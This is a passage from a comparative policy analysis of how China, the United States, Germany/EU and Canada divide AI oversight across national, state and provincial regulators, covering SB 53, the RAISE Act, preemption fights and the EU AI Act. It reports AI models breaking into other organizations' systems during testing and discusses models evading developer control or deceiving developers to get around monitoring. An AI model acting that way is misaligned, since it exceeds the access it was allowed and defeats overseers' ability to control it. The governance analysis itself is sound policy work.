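The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has changed this system only modestly. Its new Article 20 directs the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision. According to The Legal 500, the article creates no detailed duties for companies. But it puts AI oversight into a national statute for the first time, which gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules.

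### Overlapping ministries

Even in a centralized country, a chatbot company may answer to several national authorities. The CAC handles filing and online content. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write its technical standards. The market regulator handles consumer protection and unfair competition, while the police pursue fraud and other crimes. The health and financial regulators oversee AI in their own fields.

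Some of these powers overlap. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms forbid companies from using customers' habits to charge them unfair prices, as 解 and colleagues note, but the market regulator also handles algorithmic discrimination. The two could reach different conclusions about the same shopping app. Ethics reviews can also overlap with the CAC's filing reviews. Since March 2026, rules that the industry ministry helped issue have required most organizations working on AI to submit that work to an internal ethics committee. Models with a large effect on public opinion may also need a review by outside experts. A popular chatbot could therefore face both an ethics review and a CAC filing review because it influences public opinion.

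Chinese ministries rarely argue in public, so their overlapping responsibilities are easier to document than any rivalry behind them. They cooperate on some rules, such as those on companion chatbots, which five national bodies issued jointly. But the industry ministry and the internet regulator have different jobs, so one may consider a delay prudent when the other worries about losing a market. A draft law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk AI. This would settle who is responsible, but would also remove some of the chances for one agency to catch what another misses.

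Under the ethics rules, highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings may need outside review. This provision comes closer to addressing the problem of losing control of an AI system than anything in the testing standard. However, the organization's own committee conducts the first review, and it may find it hard to stop a project that the company's leaders want.

### What the provinces gain

Local governments have strong reasons to help AI companies get approved. The Beijing Municipal Government advertises its lead, and its *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) put the city's share of filed models at 30% in January. By late October the city had 325, according to 中华网's *北京市新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务 累计达325款* (2026), or about 26% of the national total. There is a lot of money behind the competition, with AI companies in the city raising more than 95 billion yuan in the first half of the year,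 according to the municipal government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026).

The city's internet office coaches applicants one by one and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This may help safety, because a good coach can explain what a company has to fix, and a shorter wait gives companies less reason to launch without filing. But the office also judges the applications it helps prepare, and officials may find it awkward to refuse an application when their city celebrates the number of approvals.

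Other cities are competing for the same companies, which gives those companies the leverage over officials that Wu describes. In July 2026 Hangzhou and Xiamen published draft regulations to promote the industry, as Shenzhen and Shanghai had done earlier, and Wuhan proposed to subsidize the computing costs of companies that build AI agents. Hangzhou's draft also provides for safety assessments and emergency responses.

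The CAC's final decision limits local favouritism. If Hangzhou's officials forward a weak application to please a local company, the CAC can reject it. Favouritism is more dangerous where there is no national decision, as with registrations, or where the CAC depends on a province to tell it about a problem. A provincial office that investigates a local company draws attention to a fault in a product it reviewed. Officials could test for favouritism by comparing how often products from each province later break the rules, but the campaign reports don't provide those figures.

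### Frontier risks and the missing AI law

*Frontier risks* are dangers from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control. China's main document on them is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the committee behind the testing standard adopted in September 2025. The framework discusses both weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding, and the testing standard that companies use for filing has no tests for either.

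This gap follows from how China has made its rules. The law professor Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, describes them as responses to concrete, observable risks rather than hypothetical ones. Zhang, who is listed among the testing standard's drafters, adds that the 2023 measures focus on services and the content they produce, and leave room for technical development of the models. That approach has helped China regulate deepfakes and companion chatbots early, but it is poorly suited to a danger whose first observable case could be a catastrophe.

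Two recent incidents show why the distinction between services and models matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organizations' systems. 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites both to explain China's recent push for legislation. But China's filing system would not have caught either incident, because the models were still in testing and developers only have to file services offered to the public. A Chinese laboratory could have the same kind of accident months before it had to file anything with its provincial office.

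Open-weight models create a different gap in enforcement. The CAC can order a company to close its chatbot, but it can't recall copies of the underlying model from computers abroad. Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of the world's downloads of open models over the past year, ahead of American ones at 15.8%. Because the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, other countries depend on how carefully Chinese companies test their models before publishing them.

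On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up a comprehensive AI law and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Commission official Wang Ruomeng also called for countries to coordinate their warnings about vulnerabilities and other risks, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). Life-cycle standards could close the gap before release if they covered testing inside laboratories. The plan also gives companies transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out products under relaxed rules and official supervision.

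China still has no general AI law, as 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft, and the planning agency had already promised faster progress in July. The November announcement was more specific because it also called on developers and operators to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. If disclosure becomes a legal duty that covers internal tests, the CAC could learn about a dangerous model before the company applies to release it. If the duty covers only public services, officials will learn about such a model only if the company chooses to tell them or after the model has caused harm.

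## How do American states and Washington divide AI oversight?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain serious incidents to the state, even when only the company's own staff use the model. China's planners have promised a similar requirement. No US federal law requires such reports. Washington relies on older product-specific and consumer protection laws, and on voluntary agreements with developers.

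### Where the powers come from

Federal agencies mostly regulate AI as part of products they already oversee. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that diagnoses disease, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order the recall of a car whose driving software is dangerous. Neither agency can take a general chatbot off the market for helping people write malware.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a wider reach because it enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices across most of the economy. If a company advertised a chatbot as safe for children knowing it wasn't, the FTC could demand documents and go to court without an AI law. But it usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. The ban also concerns how companies treat consumers, so it is poorly suited to a model that escapes during testing.

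States can legislate on almost any subject unless federal law overrides them. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces its AI statutes and general consumer laws. Several attorneys general have sued OpenAI. Voters in most states elect the attorney general, so a president who dislikes a case can't dismiss the person bringing it. Victims can also sue. Their lawsuits come after the harm, but a court can make the company hand over internal documents, which may reveal a fault no regulator knew about.

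If a chatbot injures somebody in Ohio, the family, the state's attorney general and the FTC can each start a case without the others' permission. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this is a polyarchy. The system is much weaker before a model is released, because none of the three has a general power to inspect or delay it.

### What preemption requires

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts, or overrides, a state law by implication, for example when a company can't obey both or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A federal agency's rules can preempt state law as well, but only within the authority Congress gave the agency.

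An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct government lawyers to sue a state, or to direct officials to withhold money where Congress has left them that choice. An order doesn't change a company's duties under California law, so a company that stopped reporting incidents after such an order would still be breaking state law unless a court had blocked the law. Implied preemption is also hard to prove in AI safety, because there is so little federal law for state laws to contradict.

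States also preempt local AI rules. SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, overrides any city or county rule adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how developers of those models manage catastrophic risk. Congress might preempt California's authority in much the same way.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to *large* frontier developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

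SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. China's testing standard leaves out most of these dangers, but it does test for chatbots that give harmful advice to one person at a time, which SB 53 does little about.

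A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the company must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.

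The company decides what to promise in its framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A developer that promises little can therefore comply more easily than one that promises a lot. Publication limits this somewhat. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, so rivals and journalists can see if the framework has become weaker.

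Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's design by arguing that disclosure leaves room for experiment, while technical requirements or approvals before release would base rules on hypothetical harms. This defence is reasonable as long as the state receives the incident reports, because they are how it would learn that a harm has occurred.

### Which incidents count

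Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

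The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

Three of the four categories of reportable incident under California's AI safety law require that someone has already been harmed. This became a problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the first three categories didn't apply and that it was unclear whether the fourth did. The public learned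 of the break-in because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

A month later OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes a request that developers be required to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Under OpenAI's proposal, these incidents would include conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face case. It might not cover a model that escapes its test environment but is caught before it reaches anyone else's system, although such a near miss would be the most useful kind of warning.

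### Verification, whistleblowers and penalties

Supporters call this approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law mostly supports this objection. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to test a model or demand a company's logs, so a fault left out of a report will probably go unnoticed.

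Employees could fill some of this gap. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee must reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

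The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. That law is little help if the danger is legal, as some dangers from a new technology may be.

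The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers don't face the penalty, even though they must report incidents. The law also doesn't let anyone order a company to stop using or selling a model. California has therefore used two of the four powers of oversight, writing rules and punishing, and has barely used the other two, inspecting and stopping.

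It's hard to judge how well the law has worked because the incident reports are confidential. CalMatters (2025) reported that the public can't obtain them through records requests and that even legislators may receive redacted versions. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymized summary until January 2027. No penalty under the law appears to have become public either. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed this. The Midas Project could make the allegation only because the framework was public, but it didn't have the access to OpenAI it needed to settle the dispute.

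### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Developers must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days after discovery in California. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A dedicated office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The law takes effect in January 2027.

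If a company recognizes a serious incident on 1 March, New York should know by 4 March and California by 16 March. If New York passes on the warning, California could learn of the incident up to 12 days earlier without changing its law. A second state helps much less with an incident that neither law covers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois all built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. To the extent that New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, their laws miss the same incidents.

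### The federal evaluation centre and the White House Accord

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the main federal body for testing advanced models. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in its ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker control a user's session, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. But CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model or stop a release. The executive order on frontier models that President Trump signed shortly before 4 June 2026 also made federal reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call.

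The administration extended this approach on 29 September, when Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

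*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord describes four layers of control. Developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. The first layer includes making sure that models don't hack other systems, so the accord, as written, covers the kind of incident that SB 53 missed.

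The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors still have no deadline for finishing their work.

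| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Large frontier developers | Six companies, voluntarily |
| Who hears about incidents | State emergency office, within 15 days (an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk) | State oversight office, within 72 hours | The company's own board |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors | Not required | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
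| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None |

The audits go further than anything in the two state laws, but their results go to the company's board, so an auditor could find a dangerous fault without any public authority learning of it. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord morally binding, and the White House can choose to embarrass a company that breaks its commitments.

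State law could make parts of the accord enforceable. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so if a company writes its yearly audit into the framework and then skips it, California's attorney general can seek a penalty. A company can avoid this risk by leaving the audit out of the framework. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have working controls while knowing it had none would risk a case in California and perhaps an FTC deception case.

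### The fight over preemption

In 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. The moratorium would have ended state protections without replacing them with a federal safety law, so even senators who disliked the patchwork of state laws found it hard to defend.

Trump then tried to do part of this without Congress. Broadband Breakfast reports that his executive order of 11 December 2025 created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law already preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act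 where they conflict with it. Colorado had replaced that act in May, before any court ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first serious offer of federal rules in exchange for preemption. Their 269-page draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks much like California's, with penalties of up to $1 million per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits of the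 leading developers every six months.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the new standards. This would have been a little like China's system of national rules and local enforcement, except that Washington can't give orders to state officials. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling.

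In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes as drawn from the June draft. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI would remain in force. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

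After the November elections, Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would stay in force. A Democratic House can't enact the plan alone, because Trump would have to sign it or two-thirds of both chambers would have to override his veto.

### One national standard or a national minimum

Weakest-link risk and the shortage of specialists both support a single national standard for the most capable models. Washington also has classified information about weapons that some tests require and most states lack. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers the clear rules they need while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. Preemption does not have to mean weaker rules. Under the June draft,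 a violation lasting 30 days could have cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if the state treated it as one violation.

The counterargument is that if a national standard forbids stricter state laws, states cannot correct its mistakes. The June draft appeared weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and defined catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as SB 53. If Congress had passed it immediately, and if its definition of a reportable incident had shared California's gap, no state could have closed that gap until 2029. Congress could have closed it, but it has not yet passed a frontier safety law.

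A national minimum avoids this problem. It would require audits and incident reports in lax states that now require neither, and California could still widen its definition as soon as it learned of a new kind of failure. This keeps much of a national rule's protection against weakest-link risks and leaves states able to correct the national regulator's mistakes.

Companies object that a minimum preserves the patchwork. A developer that sells one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest state on every point, so a bad rule in a large state can affect the whole country. How much this matters depends on the rule. If two states require contradictory behaviour from the same model, the developer may have to build two versions or leave a market. If they only set different deadlines for incident reports, it can send both reports by the earlier one. The FRONTIER Act concerns transparency, audits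 and reporting, where differences between state rules mostly cause this milder kind of problem.

California's SB 53 already contains a way to reduce duplicate reporting. The state's emergency office may accept a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer can then follow the federal rule alone. This saves paperwork, but the federal rule doesn't have to require developers to send reports to California, so the state might give up its own early warning and depend on Washington to share the information.

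If federal law sets a national minimum, somebody must also decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose the federal law requires confidential incident reports within three days, while a state requires public reports within 15 days. Officials would learn of incidents sooner under the federal law, but the state's rule would let outside researchers look for the same fault in other models. Unless Congress says how to compare the two, judges will have to decide, and developers may spend years in court before they know which rule applies.

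## How do Germany and Canada share the work between levels of government?

EU law has already settled for Germany much of what Americans are still debating. The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state and generally stops them from adding their own restrictions on building or selling AI, so neither Germany's parliament nor Bavaria's could simply copy SB 53. Canada, by contrast, has no general AI law at either level of government, and privacy commissioners conducted its most thorough investigation of a chatbot.

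### Three layers in Germany

At the top layer, the European Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, while California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. The Commission has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, so little is known about how it will use them.

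Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, which may leave a gap like the one California discovered after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

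Which authority supervises a chatbot depends on whether the same company made both the chatbot and the model inside it. The AI Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI made both. If a German company builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's model, a German authority supervises the chatbot. If that authority needs technical details about the model and can't get them, it can ask the AI Office, which has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Even if those details revealed a fault, the German authority couldn't use the Act to order OpenAI to change the model.

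The middle layer is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also regulates electricity and telephone networks. Germany's implementing law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), makes it responsible for every AI system that the law doesn't assign to somebody else. The law assigns quite a lot to others, including the third layer, the sixteen states (Länder):

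| AI system | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model, or a chatbot from the same maker | EU AI Office |
| Software that a private company uses to rank job applicants | Federal Network Agency |
| Software that a bank uses to decide on loans | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| AI inside a toy or a lift | The existing product safety authority, which may be a state one |
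| High-risk AI that the federal police use | An independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency |
| AI that a state's own offices use | An authority chosen by that state |
| AI that newspapers and broadcasters use for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen by the state |

Data protection authorities also supervise AI. Every state has its own, and a federal commissioner covers federal bodies and a few industries. They enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies whenever an AI system handles personal data. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argues that these authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Federal Network Agency does. That is plausible, since most business software handles personal data and the GDPR has been in force since 2018.

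Germany's Federal Network Agency runs a central complaints office that forwards each complaint to the right authority and, if another AI supervisor is responsible, tells the person which one. This should help authorities detect problems, because a worried user is unlikely to know whether BaFin or a state office supervises a particular chatbot.

Other parts of the law look weaker. If the Federal Network Agency suspects that a federal tax office's AI breaks the Act, it can enforce the rules only with the finance ministry's agreement. The agency can set the ministry a deadline, but if they still disagree when it passes, the ministry takes over the case. The ministry could then decide whether a tax office under its own charge had broken the law. The independent chamber is better protected, since nobody may give it instructions. However, its three members are the agency's president and vice-presidents,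 so it is unlikely to provide a second opinion on their own mistakes.

### How one authority's decision spreads

Under the AI Act, one country's restriction on an AI system can extend to the rest of the EU. When a German authority finds that a system sold in several EU countries breaks the rules, it must inform the Commission and the other countries. If it then restricts the system and nobody objects within three months, the Act treats the restriction as justified, and the other countries must restrict the system too.

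This is much stronger than any link between the American states, but it may still be slow. In the earlier medical chatbot example, the region's early ban was worthwhile only if everyone else followed before about day 43, and a three-month wait would end around day 100. Other countries can act sooner, and a company that loses one market may fix the product everywhere, but neither is certain.

Inside Germany, coordination depends more on persuasion. A centre at the Federal Network Agency helps other authorities with difficult cases when they ask, and it can set up a committee of federal and state officials to encourage consistent decisions. The internet industry association eco (2026) complains that the centre has no authority to issue instructions. If Saxony's authority accepts a system that Hesse's considers dangerous, the centre can bring the two together but, unlike China's CAC, can't overrule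 either.

### A late law and later deadlines

EU countries had to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025, according to the draft law that the German government sent to the Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents the state governments. The Bundestag, the main parliamentary chamber, passed the law only on 11 June 2026. An attempt to send it to a mediation committee failed, as Pappelbaum reported in *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). The law took effect on 29 July, according to Schäfer in *Bundesnetzagentur*. Germany was therefore almost a year late. The EU AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI, such as some forms of social scoring, had applied since February 2025, but Germany had no authority formally in charge of enforcing them until the law took effect.

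The EU has also postponed many of the rules that the new supervisors are supposed to enforce. According to Politikexpress' *KI-Verordnung* (2026), companies and authorities had spent two years preparing for 2 August 2026. By then, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus had moved the deadline for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside products such as toys now start in August 2028. The delay gives German authorities time to recruit and train staff. Until the rules apply, someone who loses a job because of faulty software has to rely mainly on older anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

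### States that wanted less power

German states usually carry out federal laws themselves and often defend that right, but in March 2026 they asked to give some of it up. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, objected that the draft law left the supervision of AI inside regulated products to existing state and federal authorities. It wanted the Federal Network Agency to do this instead, and argued that the government's principle of one authority for each product would create duplicate structures (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung*, 2026).

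The Bundesrat was mainly worried about expertise. Supervising AI takes specialized staff, and if the federal government and all sixteen states built separate teams, they would compete for the same people and might reach inconsistent decisions. The Bundesrat therefore proposed allowing a state to sign a treaty handing the supervision of its own offices' AI to a federal agency. Here the states themselves raised the problem described earlier, in which 60 specialists were spread too thinly across ten states.

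German states, for example, develop tax software jointly, and one state often writes a program that all of them use. Under the draft, up to sixteen authorities could each have to assess the same program. The Bundesrat proposed that only the authority in the state that developed it should do so, and that its conclusion should bind the others. It also wanted the coordination centre to study a wider version of this idea, called "one checks for all".

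This would save a lot of work, but a mistake by one state's authority could then affect all the others. If Bavaria's authority missed a fault that wrongly flagged taxpayers for fraud, the other fifteen states would have accepted the program without checking it themselves. As a compromise, a second state could repeat the assessment only for the programs that could do the most harm.

The final law contains neither the treaty option nor the special rule for tax software. It also keeps the chamber at the Federal Network Agency, although the Bundesrat had warned that the AI Act requires a data protection authority or a similarly independent body to supervise AI in policing, migration and the courts. According to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*, the opposition and civil society groups complained about weak protection of fundamental rights and a muddle of federal and state responsibilities.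 Business associations welcomed the legal certainty.

### Driverless cars need two approvals

The AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle safety law, where Germany divides the work more clearly. Under its 2021 law on autonomous driving, a company that wants to run driverless taxis in Hamburg needs the Federal Motor Transport Authority to approve the vehicle and a Hamburg authority to approve the area where it will operate. A person known as the technical supervisor must be able to deactivate the car remotely.

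This arrangement gives each decision to the level of government that knows more about it. Hamburg's officials know which junctions confuse visitors and which underpasses flood, while a federal agency can employ engineers who understand sensors and braking. The company also avoids having all sixteen states examine the same car separately.

The two approvals check different things, however. If the software fails to recognize a child in a wheelchair, Hamburg's officials probably won't discover it by studying the road network. Like every other state, Hamburg depends on the federal agency to find such faults. The same agency approved Volkswagen's diesel cars before their emissions software was discovered. The states are better placed to notice problems once the cars are running. Hamburg could then withdraw its approval of the area and stop the service locally, but only the federal agency could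 withdraw the vehicle's approval for the whole country.

### Berlin against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot app that became popular in Europe in January 2025. The app sent users' personal data to servers in China. The GDPR allows such transfers only if the data keep a level of protection similar to the EU's. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek hadn't shown that the data were protected to that level.

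Because DeepSeek had no office in the EU, no single European authority had the lead, and each could act for its own territory. On 6 May 2025 Kamp asked the company to remove its app from German app stores, stop the transfers, or make them lawful. DeepSeek didn't comply. After coordinating with her counterparts in Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen, she reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under another EU law, the Digital Services Act.

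A state office serving fewer than four million people could reach users across Germany because nearly everyone gets apps from the same two stores. But Kamp's report was only a request to stop DeepSeek's app nationwide. Apple and Google had to examine the complaint but could make their own decision, and neither announced a removal in the weeks that followed. Even a removal would have left DeepSeek's website and downloadable models available, although people who run a model on their own computer don't have to send their data to China.

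Italy's national data protection authority had moved much faster, ordering DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January, 96 days before Kamp's first request and 148 days before her report to the app stores. The Italian and Berlin authorities both apply the GDPR, so comparing them is closer to a fair test of centralization than any comparison with China. But this is only one case, and Italy's authority has a reputation for acting early. A less assertive national regulator might have waited as long as Berlin did. The Italian order also shows the benefit of having many authorities at the European level, since it gave the others an early public warning.

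### Why Canada has no general AI law

The Canadian government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. Critics objected that it left too much detail to later regulations, and that the new AI commissioner would work under the industry minister, whose department also promotes AI. Bill C-27 would also have let the federal privacy commissioner issue binding orders to companies, but it died when the parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025.

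Canada's government published a new AI strategy in June 2026, with plans for laws on particular harms. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* praises Canada's clear rules for the government's own use of AI, but notes that the country hasn't named a clear oversight authority for private companies and relies on them to comply voluntarily.

Privacy law partly fills the gap. The federal law, PIPEDA, covers commercial activity in most of Canada. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta have their own laws, which the federal government recognizes as "substantially similar" and which generally replace PIPEDA for business inside those provinces. PIPEDA still applies when data cross a provincial or national border. A shop in Vancouver that keeps a customer list therefore mostly answers to British Columbia's privacy commissioner, but a chatbot company that sends Vancouver residents'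 conversations to California may also answer to the federal one.

OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the British Columbia and federal commissioners couldn't both have authority over the same matter. The commissioners replied that the two laws were designed to work together, and that the province's appeal court had recently confirmed British Columbia's role in another joint investigation. The overlap leaves Canada with several regulators that have authority over the same product, which the German law is designed to avoid in most cases.

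Privacy law can apply to a chatbot because its maker trains it on personal information. It offers much less basis for regulating a model that helps somebody make a weapon, or for deciding whether a company should warn the police about a dangerous user, a question that arose after the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

### The joint investigation of ChatGPT

In April 2023, Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. A month later, the federal office replaced that case with a joint investigation involving the commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four offices wanted to pool their expertise and avoid duplicating work, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities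 into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published on 6 May 2026, contains the findings of all four regulators. They examined seven issues: whether OpenAI collected only the information it needed, and for appropriate purposes; whether it had valid consent; whether it was open about its practices; whether ChatGPT's statements about people were accurate enough; whether people could see and correct their information; how long OpenAI kept it; and whether the company took responsibility for complying with the law.

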